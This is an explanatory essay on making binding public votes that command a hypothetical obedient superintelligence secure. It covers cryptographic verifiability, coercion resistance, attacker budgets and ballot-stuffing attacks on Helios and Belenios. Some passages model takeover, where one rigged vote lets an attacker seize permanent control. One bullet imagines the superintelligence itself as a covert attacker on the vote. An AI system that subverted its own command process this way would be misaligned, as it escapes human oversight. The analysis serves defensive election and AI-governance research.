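# Secure and coercion-resistant voting on commands to a superintelligence

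## What an election must prove, and what changes when the ballot commands a superintelligence

An obedient superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than humans, that carries out the instructions of whoever holds authority over it. Suppose somebody builds one and the public exercises authority over it by voting. If a proposal wins a mass vote and officials certify the result, it becomes a voted command, which the superintelligence executes.

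Under this arrangement, an attacker can take control of the superintelligence by corrupting the vote, without breaking into the system or bribing its builders, because the system will execute a command from a rigged vote exactly as it would one from an honest vote. Can a mass vote stay trustworthy when winning it gives control of the system, a larger prize than election officials have ever had to defend? And can it stay trustworthy when the system itself runs the election, from the voter roll to the count?

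Researchers in cryptography, statistics and computer security have worked for decades on votes whose results nobody has to take on trust. They were thinking of elections for parliaments and presidents, but their definitions also apply to votes on commands to a superintelligence.

### Consultation and binding votes

Some proposals for public control of advanced AI come from the people who build it. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said in 2016 that the company wanted a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board, as The New Atlantis recounts. He later described a governing document that representatives of world governments would write. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for pilot schemes with at least 500 participants each, and called them a step towards democratic oversight of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly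 a system that matches people across cognitive work) and ultimately of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has said that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI and has suggested oversight by a combination of elected governments.

Academics have proposed more detailed schemes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats the making of an AI system as a chain of collective decisions, starting with whether to authorise the system at all, and applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that 100 randomly selected Americans choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) objects that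 fearful voters would halt technical progress and that the market already registers what people want.

Most of these schemes consult the public but leave the decision to others. OpenAI described its experiments as "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions". Frazier's council would be partly binding, since a company that refused its constitutions would lose only its federal contracts. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* complains that when Anthropic convened around 1,000 Americans to revise the constitution of its Claude models, the company alone decided whether and how to use what they said.

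Lazar and Pascal (2023) write in *AGI and Democracy*, an essay from Harvard's Ash Center, that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control." Whoever accepts the inputs has already set the agenda and chosen where inputs are welcome. When investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, Lazar and Pascal expect that money to determine the agenda. They want the public to decide whether anyone should build AGI at all, and they want a publicly funded developer to work alongside the private ones.

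A binding vote removes a safeguard, because the sponsor can no longer ignore the result. A company that suspects fraud in a consultation can drop the findings, so an attacker who rigs one gains at most some influence over the people who will make the decision. Once a voted command is certified, nobody has that discretion, so the tally has to be right.

A superintelligence might also skip the ballot and infer what people want from what they write and do. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives a reason to keep the ballot. A voter who marks a ballot decides for herself that her preference will count as one vote, whereas an AI system that reads her words weights them by a process that hardly anyone can interpret.

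### Convincing the losers without exposing the voters

An election must produce a correct result and also prove that it is correct. In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) argue that an outcome should convince everybody, especially the losers, and leave them no valid ground for a challenge. Because the losers have no reason to trust the winners, the officials or the makers of the machines, Bernhard and colleagues assume that nobody can trust any person or device involved. The election must therefore produce evidence that any observer can check.

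The secret ballot limits what that evidence may contain. Before the Australian colonies introduced uniform ballot papers in 1856, each party could print its own, and the size and style of a man's ballot revealed his vote. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) describes two trivial systems at opposite extremes. In one, every voter signs her ballot, so anyone can verify the count but no vote is private. In the other, a sealed box takes in the ballots and announces a winner, which keeps every vote private but makes the count impossible to verify. Shops solve a similar problem with receipts, but a receipt showing a vote would give a vote buyer the proof he wants before he pays. Voters must therefore be unable to prove how they voted, even if they want to.

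Verifiable results and secret ballots both matter more when the vote commands a superintelligence. The losers must accept that a very capable system will act against their wishes, so they will want better evidence of the result than an official's word. Voters may also fear reprisals from a faction that could soon direct that system.

If 10 million people vote on a single command, with 5.1 million in favour and 4.9 million against, an attacker can defeat it by switching 100,001 votes, which makes the result 4,999,999 to 5,000,001. That is about 1% of all votes, or one in 51 of the command's supporters. Each switched vote moves the margin by two, so an attacker who can only add false ballots or keep supporters at home needs 200,001. The 100,001 votes could be switched by hacking voting machines, by tampering with the count, or by bribing or threatening voters, and a defence against one of these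 methods does not stop the others.

### Encryption, and proofs that give nothing away

*End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014), a pamphlet for non-specialists, starts with a bad design and improves it until it reaches the modern one. The first design publishes every voter's name beside her vote. Each voter can check her own line and everyone can add up the column, but all votes are public. If pseudonyms replace the names, voters can still reveal theirs to a coercer, and a dishonest authority could give the same pseudonym to several people likely to vote alike, so that all of them check a single line. The modern design therefore publishes the names and encrypts the votes.

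In public-key encryption, anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. Keeler and Smyth demonstrate ElGamal encryption, which several voting systems use, with numbers small enough to follow by hand. They keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 23.

- The election authority picks a private key, 6, and computes 5 to the power 6. The remainder is 8, and 8 becomes the public key.
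- A voter in favour votes 1; a voter against votes 0. Someone in favour picks a random number, say 3, and computes 5 to the power 3, which leaves 10. She then computes 8 to the power 3, which leaves 6. This is her mask. She multiplies the mask by 5 to the power of her vote, which gives 30 and leaves 7. Her encrypted ballot is the pair (10, 7).
- The authority raises the 10 to the power of its private key, 6, and gets the mask, 6, without ever having learned her random number. It then looks for the number that leaves 7 when multiplied by 6. The answer is 5, which is 5 to the power 1, so she voted 1.

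An outsider sees 5, 8, 23 and the pair. Recovering the private key from the 8 is easy on a clock of 23 hours, but as far as anyone knows, no ordinary computer could feasibly do it when the numbers have hundreds of digits. Keeler and Smyth note that a large quantum computer would break ElGamal, though other families of encryption have no comparable known weakness.

Without the random number, a snoop could encrypt a 1 himself and look for matching ballots. If the random number is 5 instead of 3, the same vote becomes (20, 11), and nothing visible shows that the two pairs encrypt the same vote. Multiplying two encrypted ballots together also gives an encryption of the sum of their votes, so officials can add up ballots without decrypting any of them.

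A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that the ballots were added honestly without opening them. It convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose someone wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour, one red and one green. The friend hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. A person who sees the colours will always answer correctly, while a person who is bluffing has to guess and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After enough rounds the friend is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

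In an election, officials publish a proof of this kind that the announced total matches the encrypted ballots. Each voter must also prove that her ballot contains a permitted value, without revealing which one. Otherwise, in a scheme that keeps an encrypted total for each side, a cheat could encrypt 300,000 in place of a 1 and overturn the result in the ten-million example with a single ballot. There is no friend to ask each voter random questions, so her software derives the questions by running her published data through a scrambling function whose output she cannot control.

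### What voters and observers can check

The encrypted ballots and the proofs go on a bulletin board, a public list that officials can add to but nobody can remove entries from. Everyone must see the same list, so a voter at home and a journalist abroad who download it on election night should get identical files. If the operator could show each voter a private version with her ballot on it and count from another, finding her ballot on the list would not show that it was counted.

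With such a board, an election can be end-to-end verifiable, meaning that people can check the whole path of a vote without trusting the machines. This property has three parts.

- *Cast as intended.* The encrypted ballot contains the choice that the voter made. For example, she has the machine encrypt a trial ballot, then orders it to open that ballot, and sees whether her choice is inside.
- *Recorded as cast.* The ballot reached the board unchanged. For example, she compares the code on her paper receipt with the entry beside her name.
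- *Tallied as recorded.* The total follows from the ballots on the board. For example, a newspaper runs its own software over the full list and confirms the result.

A gap in any one of the three parts could affect 100,001 votes. The parts also do not cover ballots from people who do not exist, so Bernhard and colleagues add that observers should be able to check the list of who voted.

Benaloh and colleagues warn that a verifiable election produces no meaningful evidence if nobody verifies it. A modest share of voters checking is enough, provided the machine cannot predict who will check. Complaints also need evidence, because if receipts are easy to forge, losers can invent errors and discredit an honest count, as some surely would in a vote over a superintelligence.

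*On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) sets a more general test. A voting system is software independent if an unnoticed fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. For example, if hackers alter the scanners that read paper ballots, a hand count of the same ballots exposes the false total, whereas a touchscreen machine without paper leaves no record to check its total against. Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software independent if officials can also correct the outcome without a new election. Bernhard and colleagues observe that one could demand the same independence from hardware, from the custody of paper or from cryptographic assumptions. An obedient superintelligence that helps run the vote would belong on that list.

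### What nobody must be able to learn

Ballot secrecy means that nobody can learn how a given person voted, beyond what the result reveals (a unanimous result exposes everyone's vote). For example, the official who runs the server can see that Anna voted but not which side she chose. Encryption ensures this only while no single official holds the decryption key, so election designers usually split the key among several trustees. If decryption requires any three of five trustees to cooperate, two corrupt trustees learn nothing.

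An attacker can also copy the encrypted ballots from a public board, with the voters' names, and wait for technology that can decrypt them. A superintelligence could make that wait very short. Bernhard and colleagues describe a defence by the cryptographers Moran and Naor, called everlasting privacy, in which the secrecy of the ballots does not depend on any calculation being hard. The integrity of the count does, but an attacker would have to do the calculation while the election is running.

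Receipt-freeness is stricter than ballot secrecy. It requires that a voter be unable to prove to anyone else how she voted, even if she wants to. If a man pays her $500 to vote against the command, she could show him the same evidence if she had voted for it. The simple scheme above is not receipt-free. If the voter who posted (10, 7) kept her random number, 3, she can give it to the buyer. Without breaking the encryption, he can then redo the calculation and check that the result matches the ballot beside her name.

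Coercion resistance is stricter still. It means that a voter can appear to obey a coercer who gives orders before, during and after voting, and still cast the vote she wants. Instead of proof of a particular choice, the coercer may demand that she stay at home, tick whichever name comes first on a shuffled ballot, or surrender her credential, the secret that entitles her to cast one counted vote. For example, if a violent husband demands the credential, his wife can give him a false one that seems to work and later vote with the real one.

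This last property conflicts with verification. Hiding who abstained means hiding who voted, while showing that only eligible people voted seems to require naming them. Some schemes do both, but they are complex. None can help a voter whose coercer watches her throughout the voting period. A polling booth gives her a few minutes alone, but voting by phone at home may not. In 2017, Bernhard and colleagues listed a usable, verifiable and coercion-resistant remote voting system as an open problem. Dzieduszycka-Suinat, Murray and colleagues had set out requirements for a public election over the internet in *The Future of Voting* (2015), and concluded that it was unclear whether anyone could build a system to meet them.

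## Estimating how much an attacker would spend

Security planners compare an attack's cost with its expected gain. A rational attacker would spend up to the value of winning multiplied by how much the attack raises the chance of winning. If an office is worth $10 million to a candidate and a fraud would raise her chance of winning it from 50% to 80%, the fraud is worth at most $3 million to her, and less if she fears prison. By this reasoning, a defence is good enough once it makes the fraud cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

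### The price of the US House of Representatives

Kocher and Schneier (2004), in *Insider Risks in Elections*, complained that technical work on voting considered only how hard an attack would be and ignored what it would be worth. To address this, they looked at the 2002 congressional elections. The Democrats needed 13 more seats for a clear majority in the House, and switching 49,469 votes would have won those seats. That was just over 1% of the votes in those 13 races, and less than 0.1% of the 70 million votes in all contested House races. In the Senate, switching 20,703 votes in two states would have been enough.

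Kocher and Schneier estimated the value of stealing House elections in two ways. They first looked at individual races. House candidates typically spent $3 million to $4 million, so turning a dead heat into a certain victory was easily worth $3 million, or $60,000 for each percentage point of added chance. A careful thief would switch about 5,000 votes per race, since 13 one-vote victories would look odd. That makes each vote worth $600, which they cut to $400 to allow for legal risk and moral scruples. They then estimated the value of the whole chamber. Congressional candidates had legally raised over $600 million, and on that basis they put the value of stealing the House at more than $100 million to the party that would otherwise lose.

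Spread over 49,469 votes, $100 million is about $2,000 a vote. That is more than three times the seat-by-seat price, because a majority is worth more than 13 separate seats. The true figure may well be higher, since lawful spending by donors is an unreliable measure of what power is worth when each donor hopes that others will pay.

These estimates showed what needed protection. In a close race, switching a tenth of the opposition's votes on a machine that takes 250 votes was worth $5,000, enough to make machines in an unlocked storeroom a target. If a quarter of precincts used the same type of machine, malicious software in it could change control of the House without leaving a detectable statistical trace.

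### The sum for ten million votes

Nobody knows what control of a superintelligence would be worth, so this estimate uses 1% of one year's world output as a placeholder. In April, the *World Economic Outlook* (2026) from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast 2026 output of $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, 1% of which is $1.26 trillion. Reversing the result in the ten-million example takes 100,001 switched votes, so the attacker can spend up to $12.6 million on each, about 6,000 times the House figure. The IMF's October forecast, which Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports, is slightly higher and raises the amount per vote to $12.8 million.

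The attacker does not know the margin in advance and would probably switch more votes than he needs. If he switches 200,000, he can still spend $6.3 million on each. If he switches 100,001 but expects to succeed only one time in ten, he can spend $1.26 million on each. If the prize is a hundred times smaller than the placeholder, he can spend $126,000 a vote, which is still about 60 times what the House was worth.

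All these figures are upper limits on what an attacker would rationally pay. The attack itself may cost very little, and vote buyers in ordinary elections have usually paid tiny sums. Almost no one except a large government could raise $1.26 trillion, which is about 4% of annual output in the United States and 6% in China. But an attacker does not need the money beforehand, because he can promise his accomplices a share of whatever the superintelligence produces for him.

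The calculation for voting machines changes in the same way. If a quarter of the 10 million voters used one type of machine, those machines would record about 1,275,000 votes for the command. Software that switched 8% of those votes would reverse the result, and a programmer able to insert it could charge up to $1.26 trillion.

### What money can buy

With that budget, an attacker can get past any defence that relies on a few people staying honest. He could pay 1,000 insiders $1 billion each and still have a fifth of the money left. Kocher and Schneier warned of well-funded opponents who would join design teams, infiltrate factories, make malicious chips and tamper with compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. An attacker can also buy unreported software flaws or pay specialists to search for new ones for years. Criminal penalties would also deter people much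 less, because an attacker who wins command of a superintelligence may be able to protect everyone who helped him.

The Brennan Center's *The Machinery of Democracy* (2006), a report by a task force that Lawrence Norden chaired, rates each attack by the number of informed participants it needs. These are people whose help is necessary and who know enough to foil or expose the plan, so a poll worker who unknowingly installs a corrupted update does not count. The task force considered measuring attacks in dollars but decided against it because the attacks it studied were cheap compared with what campaigns legally spend.

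On this measure, paying 100,001 voters to switch sides is very difficult because it needs 100,001 informed participants. Corrupting the software that encrypts the ballots might need two or three. Suppose each participant has an independent 1% chance of giving the plan away. Three people would then have a 97% chance of keeping the secret, 100 people a 37% chance, and 1,000 people about one chance in 23,000. Enormous bribes might cut each person's chance of talking to 0.1%, but 1,000 people would probably still be found out. The chances are not independent in practice, because one frightened accomplice can make others talk and a credible threat can silence all of them. Still, a defender should want every workable attack to need hundreds of people who understand it.

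Money also does little to help an attacker defeat some of the cryptography and the random checks. Well-chosen encryption should hold even against a rich attacker, unless his money speeds up the arrival of a large quantum computer. If officials wait until the ballots are locked away, then roll dice in public to choose which ones to check, he cannot pay to learn the choice in advance. He also cannot buy back a public list of ballots once thousands of people have downloaded it. These protections don't stop him from paying or threatening voters before they vote, because the ballots they then cast are genuine.

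### Who the attackers would be

Kocher and Schneier's list of adversaries includes system developers, election insiders, foreign governments, extremists and partisan operatives. They point out that for an extremist, fraud is much safer than violence and much more likely to work. A vote on commands to a superintelligence would attract all of these adversaries and some others.

- *States.* A government can raise the money, has intelligence services, and can shelter its agents from foreign police. The superintelligence's actions could affect every country, so every government would have a reason to interfere, including those whose citizens have no vote.
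- *AI developers.* A binding vote takes away a company's discretion over its own system. Its engineers know that system better than anyone, and they may not need to touch a ballot if they can change what the system accepts as a certified result.
- *Current officeholders.* They appoint election officials, and they may decide who can vote and what the question says.
- *Election staff and suppliers.* They are few and often modestly paid, and they handle the equipment.
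- *Companies, rich individuals and movements* with a strong interest in one particular command.
- *The superintelligence itself.* The hypothetical makes it obedient, but its builders could have failed without noticing. It would need no payroll, and no accomplice who might confess.

Officeholders and developers can also bias a vote without breaking any rule. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys ways to manipulate an AI system that follows the combined values of a society. The designers of such a system must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They cannot settle this by asking what society values, because the answer depends on those choices. They can therefore count only their allies, ask loaded questions or draw districts to suit themselves. In the ten-million example, officeholders could defeat the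 command at almost no cost by striking 200,001 known supporters off the roll.

Baum also describes an attacker who kills everyone who disagrees with him. A system built to follow the values of everyone alive at the time would then follow the killer's values, which rewards the killing. Voting has the same weakness, even if the survivors' ballots are counted honestly.

### Whether one capture would be permanent

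A party that stole the House in 2002 would have had two years before voters could remove it, and the Senate, the president, the courts and the press could all have opposed it during that time. Anyone who seizes power today also needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and any of them may refuse.

Control of a superintelligence could end that balance. A person no longer needs soldiers and officials to cooperate if he commands a system that can do their work and plan better than any opponent. He can refuse the legislature's order to hand the system over, and the superintelligence can defeat an army sent to enforce that order. This holds whether a democracy or a dictatorship built the system. An attacker who rigged a single vote could use his first command to keep any later vote from mattering.

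This conclusion depends on one system being far stronger than anything that could oppose it. If progress were slow, many parties held systems of similar strength, and no new generation could overpower all the copies of the last one, the other parties could resist anyone who captured one system. These conditions would be hard to arrange because the most capable AI systems need very expensive computers, their owners have commercial reasons not to share them, and spreading them widely would give them to people who would misuse them.

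The superintelligence's builders could also train it to refuse any command that would abolish elections or strip people of their rights, which would limit what a fraudster could gain. This protection works only if no later command can remove it, so nobody could correct the builders' mistakes. It could also stop people from adopting a better form of government. And it gives great power to whoever directs the training, though laws and inspectors may still be able to restrain them at that early stage.

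An attacker might also need time, because people still staff the power stations and data centres. A delay before a command takes effect would give the staff a chance to act if they learned that the vote's result was false. How much time they would have depends on how far the system's abilities exceed theirs, which nobody knows.

Planners can include the chance of permanent control in their estimate. Suppose control is worth 1% of world output every year, and a dollar next year counts for about 95 cents today. Permanent control is then worth about 20 times one year's control, or $25 trillion. If a capture has a 10% chance of being permanent and would otherwise last a year, the expected prize is $3.7 trillion, almost three times the placeholder.

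### Repeating the vote

If one capture may be permanent, a low risk in each vote is not enough, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of capturing each vote, the chance that no vote is captured is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of votes.

- With one vote a year for ten years, it is 0.99 to the power 10, or 90.4%, so the chance of a capture is nearly 10%.
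- With a vote every month there are 120 votes, and the chance of a capture is 70%.
- With a vote every week there are 520 votes, and it is 99.5%.

To run weekly votes at the same ten-year risk as yearly ones, officials would have to cut the chance of capture per vote by a factor of about 50, to about one in 5,000.

The calculation assumes that the risk in each vote is independent. If instead there were a 1% chance that the voting system had a fatal flaw from the start, and it were otherwise unbreakable, ten years of weekly votes would carry the same 1% risk as a single vote. Real systems fall somewhere between these cases. Frequent votes give officials practice and let them repair faults that failed attacks expose. They also let the attacker, who needs to succeed only once, learn, save his money and wait for a week when turnout is low and the margin is thin.

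### Making the prize smaller

Holding fewer votes makes each one a better target, because it settles more. The alternative is to limit what a single vote can command. The rules could confine a command to one subject, such as a vaccine programme, or to a fixed share of the system's computing power, and could make it expire unless voters renew it. The attacker's budget falls in proportion to what is at stake.

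| What a false result wins | Value | Budget per switched vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of world output every year, permanently | $25 trillion | $250 million |
| The same for one year | $1.26 trillion | $12.6 million |
| The same for one month | $105 billion | $1.05 million |
| The same for one week | $24 billion | $240,000 |
| One project worth $200 million | $200 million | $2,000 |

Expiry dates alone leave the attacker's budget far too high, since even a week of control would justify paying 120 times the price of a vote in the House example. Getting back to that price would mean limiting each vote to commands worth at most about $200 million, which is very little to ask of a superintelligence. But small commands also make repeated attacks less dangerous. If an attacker captured 1% of 520 weekly votes, he would win about five minor commands over ten years, and later votes could reverse most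 of them.

If a vote could lift the limits on commands, an attacker would save his money for that vote, because winning it would give him everything the limits had kept out of reach. But making the limits permanent would prevent anyone from correcting them. A command that looks small could also have large effects, for example if it asked the superintelligence to redesign the voting software.

A compromise is to demand a larger majority for lifting the limits. Suppose 4.9 million of the 10 million voters genuinely want them gone. Under simple majority rule, the attacker must switch 100,001 votes. If the rules require 60%, he must switch 1.1 million. With a permanent prize of $25 trillion, he can still afford about $23 million for each. The higher threshold helps because switching 1.1 million votes is likely to need more accomplices and leave more traces.

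## Keeping false voters off the roll

A vote on commands to a superintelligence might be open to the adult citizens of one country or to every adult on Earth. Whoever is eligible, officials need a list of those people and a way for each of them to prove they are on it. Everyone else needs evidence that only those people voted. An election has eligibility verifiability if anyone can check that each counted ballot came from a distinct registered voter. *Election Eligibility with OpenID* (Cortier, Debant and colleagues, 2024) observes that this property has received less attention than other parts of verification, although without it whoever runs the voting server can add ballots.

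### Keeping the register

Registrations arrive in person, by email, by fax, through web forms and from other offices such as driving-licence agencies. Many people who move never tell the election office. Officials therefore clean the list by comparing it with outside records and, in the United States, with the registers of other states, as Fábrega, Cable and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems*. The comparison is hard because one person may appear under two spellings, and two people may share a name and a date of birth. Matching too loosely removes real voters, and matching too strictly leaves some people on the list twice. A vote across many countries would have more duplicates, since a person with two passports could be on two national lists.

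Fábrega and colleagues cite credible reports that actors affiliated with the Russian and Iranian governments compromised state voter registration databases in the 2016 and 2020 US elections, though they know of no evidence that anyone has altered US records on a large scale.

The proposed remedy is VRLog, a public log kept alongside the existing voter register. Whenever officials add, change or delete an entry, the software appends a record to the log, with personal details encrypted so that only authorised people can read them. A voter can check her own entry and find out whether and when it changed. Anyone can check that the register matches the log and that nobody has removed an earlier record. The prototype can handle tens of millions of entries on ordinary computers.

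With such a log, if officeholders struck 200,001 of the command's supporters off the roll in one week, any newspaper could find the spike. Spread over five years, the same deletions would come to about 110 a day, which could pass for routine cleaning unless the people removed checked their entries. The log also does not establish that a new entry belongs to a living person, so an official could gradually add 200,001 invented voters and the record would still be consistent.

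### Ballots for people who stayed at home

If enough real voters abstain, an attacker can cast ballots in their names instead of inventing voters. Suppose that in the ten-million example another 3 million people are on the roll but do not vote. If the attacker casts 200,001 of their ballots against the command, the command loses by 5,100,000 to 5,100,001. This takes about one in 15 of the unused credentials and raises turnout from 76.9% to 78.5%, which would probably not look odd.

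Frequent votes would make this attack easier, because fewer people would take part in each. If only 2 million of the 13 million vote, and they split in the same proportion, the margin is 40,000. The attacker then needs 40,001 of the 11 million unused credentials, or one in 275.

Helios is an open-source internet voting system that cryptographers have used since 2010 to elect the board of their international association. It encrypts each ballot and proves that the total is right, but in its basic design one server both checks the passwords and publishes the ballots, so a dishonest operator could carry out this attack.

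1. Shortly before voting closes, he looks up who has not voted and picks 200,001 of them.
2. For each one he encrypts a vote against the command. This takes only the public key, which everyone has.
3. He attaches the usual proof that the ballot contains a permitted value. The proof is genuine, because a vote against is permitted.
4. He posts each ballot beside an abstainer's name. He does not need her password, because nothing except his own server ever checks it.
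5. The trustees decrypt the total and prove that they did so correctly. Every proof passes.

Cortier, Galindo and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Election Verifiability for Helios under Weaker Trust Assumptions* that Helios is not fully verifiable because of this weakness, known as ballot stuffing.

An abstainer who looks at the bulletin board will find a ballot beside her name. If 1% of the 200,001 look, about 2,000 people will complain, but neither they nor the operator can prove whether they voted. Some Helios elections list voters under aliases, which lets a dishonest operator avoid these complaints. He gives two likely abstainers the same alias and casts a ballot under the spare one. If the two abstainers check, they find no ballot beside their alias and don't complain. In *Election Verifiability Revisited*, Baloglu, Bursuc and colleagues used automated proof software to search for attacks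 on Helios and found that none of the checks they considered protects abstainers from this trick.

Observers could instead question the people the board lists as having voted. About 2% of the 10.2 million ballots would be false. If observers from both sides visited 300 people drawn at random from the list, the chance of meeting only genuine voters would be 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. The visits would also expose invented voters, since no such person would live at the address. But people on the losing side might falsely deny having voted, and the check needs a public list of who voted, which conflicts with coercion resistance.

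### Two authorities instead of one

Belenios, which is based on Helios, divides the server's power. In *Features and usage of Belenios in 2022*, Cortier, Gaudry and Glondu describe a separate registrar, the credential authority, which creates a pair of linked keys for each voter. The authority emails the voter her private key and gives the server only a list of the public keys. The server separately emails her a one-time password.

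When a voter casts a ballot, her software encrypts it and signs it with her private key. A digital signature is a number that anyone can check against the public key but only the holder of the private key can produce. The server accepts the ballot if her password is correct, and publishes it with the signature. The operator has no private keys to sign ballots with, and the credential authority has no passwords, so they can add ballots only by colluding.

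Organisers ran more than 1,400 elections a year on the Belenios developers' platform in 2020 and 2021. Keeler and Smyth add that Belenios went through a certification campaign in France in 2024. Its protection depends on how organisers set it up. According to its user documentation, the highest security level requires an outside credential authority.

A measure to protect privacy leaves a gap in the design. The board lists each ballot under an anonymous credential instead of a name, and the server has no advance record of which credential belongs to which voter. *Enhanced Anonymous Credentials* (2025) describes this as a simple route to everlasting privacy, because the ballots carry no names even if someone later decrypts them. Baloglu and colleagues found that a dishonest credential authority can exploit the missing record. The authority gives Anna's private key to Boris, an accomplice who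 is also a registered voter. Boris logs in with his own password and casts a ballot signed with Anna's key. The server then links her credential to his login, so it blocks Anna when she tries to vote.

The server lets each login use only one credential, so the attacker would need tens of thousands of accomplices like Boris to reverse the result in the ten-million example. *Provably Improving Election Verifiability in Belenios* proposes two small additions to the system and proves that they strengthen it against such attacks.

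An attacker with a trillion-dollar budget would do better to bribe one well-placed person in each of the two authorities, because only two people would then have to keep the secret. Officials could split every private key among five authorities, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all five, but then every voter would need five deliveries. If 2% of deliveries failed, almost 10% of voters, or 1.25 million people, would lack a complete key. Real deliveries have failed much more often. The French legislative election of 2022 offered online voting to 1.5 million people. In two of the 11 constituencies, fewer than 40% of voters received their login details, and France had to rerun those contests in 2023.

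### Estonia's identity cards

Estonia does not have to send out voting credentials, because its citizens already carry identity cards whose chips contain a private key. A voter signs her encrypted ballot with her card. Because the signature identifies her, anyone who obtained the signed ballot and later broke the encryption could see how she voted. Estonia therefore does not publish the signed ballots, so outsiders cannot check for themselves that every ballot has a valid signature.

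In 2017 the cards' keys turned out to be weak. The cards used RSA, a form of public-key cryptography in which the chip picks two secret prime numbers and multiplies them to make the public key. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, and Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* traces the flaw to a method meant to speed up the search. The primes it produced were predictable enough for an attacker to calculate the private key from the public one. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), an attacker could theoretically impersonate a cardholder and sign documents in her name. A signature forged this way would also have worked on a ballot.

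Certification had not caught the flaw, and the state was slow to act on it.

- Austria cancelled certificates issued before 9 June 2017 and warned Estonia. Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reports that officials at first decided the warning did not concern Estonian cards.
- On 30 August the researchers who had found the flaw told Estonia directly, according to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017). Estonia informed the public in early September.
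- When the researchers published a summary, the police, who issue the cards, still saw no reason to suspend any. They kept to their plan of updating cards from November, as the Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* records.
- On 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, which stopped their holders from using them online. The Authority's 2018 review puts the number of flawed cards at 800,000.

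Estonia issued the flawed cards from October 2014 until 25 October 2017, almost two months after the researchers reported the flaw. To speed up repairs, the police extended their opening hours and set up weekend service points in shopping centres. The Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* reports 327,000 updated cards, almost half of those affected, several months before the state permanently revoked the cards that still had not been updated on 1 April 2018. New cards use elliptic-curve keys, which the faulty method does not produce. The Authority knows of no case in which anyone exploited the flaw, according to its *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed*.

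In a vote on a superintelligence, an attacker would have more reason to exploit such a flaw. He would need the keys of 200,001 abstainers, and the placeholder budget would let him spend $6.3 million calculating each one. He could also announce the flaw on the eve of the vote. Officials would then have to either accept signatures that might be forged or shut out hundreds of thousands of people. If flawed cards were more common among the command's supporters than its opponents, shutting out their holders might defeat the command.

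### Borrowing a login

Few countries have cards like Estonia's, so Cortier and colleagues propose using OpenID Connect, the standard that lets people log in to websites with a Google or Apple account. Normally the provider sends the website a signed confirmation that the user has logged in, and the website doesn't publish it. In their scheme, the provider's signature also covers the voter's ballot. The server then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid signature from an eligible voter, without naming the voter. False ballots require both a dishonest provider and a dishonest server, and voters don't have to receive anything new.

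Cortier and colleagues judge the scheme fast enough for an election the size of the French one. They concede that trusting Google or Amazon may be unacceptable in a national election and suggest state-run providers instead. Google also develops advanced AI, so it might be one of the parties suspected of cheating in a vote on commands to such a system.

### Proving that a voter is a person

All these methods assume that each credential went to a real person who did not already have one. Remote checks can no longer establish that reliably. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) warns that AI can generate realistic faces and voices, even in live video, and that institutions should reconsider how much they trust a selfie taken with an identity document.

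The oldest alternative is to register voters in person at an office. If an appointment takes 15 minutes, 13 million voters need 3.25 million hours of staff time, or about 2,000 clerks working for a year. At $50 an hour that costs $163 million, or $12.50 a voter, which is little compared with what is at stake. The greater burden falls on people who live far away, cannot travel or have no papers. Voters can also collect fake credentials at the office in private to give to a coercer. An honest clerk would issue about 6,400 credentials a year, and if 32 corrupt clerks each issued that many false credentials, they could reverse the result in the ten-million example. To guard against this, two clerks from opposing parties could approve each credential, at twice the cost.

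Fingerprints or iris scans can catch someone who registers twice with different papers. To find duplicates among 13 million people, software has to compare about 84.5 trillion pairs. If it wrongly matches one pair in a billion, it raises about 84,500 false alarms, and officials must investigate each or turn away real voters. Staff would have to take the scans in person, since AI could fake one sent from home. If a scan is stolen, the voter cannot replace her fingerprints or irises as she would a password.

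Adler and colleagues propose a credential that does not need biometrics. An issuer, such as a government that already knows its taxpayers, gives each eligible person at most one personhood credential, which she stores on her phone or computer. When she uses a website, a zero-knowledge proof shows that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. She has the same pseudonym whenever she returns to that website, so she cannot open a second account. Her pseudonyms on other websites are different, and nobody can link them, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records. Voting software could treat each election as a separate website. A person who voted twice would appear under the same pseudonym, and the software would count one ballot.

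Adler and colleagues acknowledge risks to equal access and free expression, the power that issuers and websites would gain, and the chance of attack or error. They favour several competing issuers so that power isn't concentrated in one. Having several issuers suits an online forum, where a few extra accounts do little harm, but not an election. If five issuers each gave everyone a credential, 50,001 people casting four extra votes each could reverse the result in the ten-million example.

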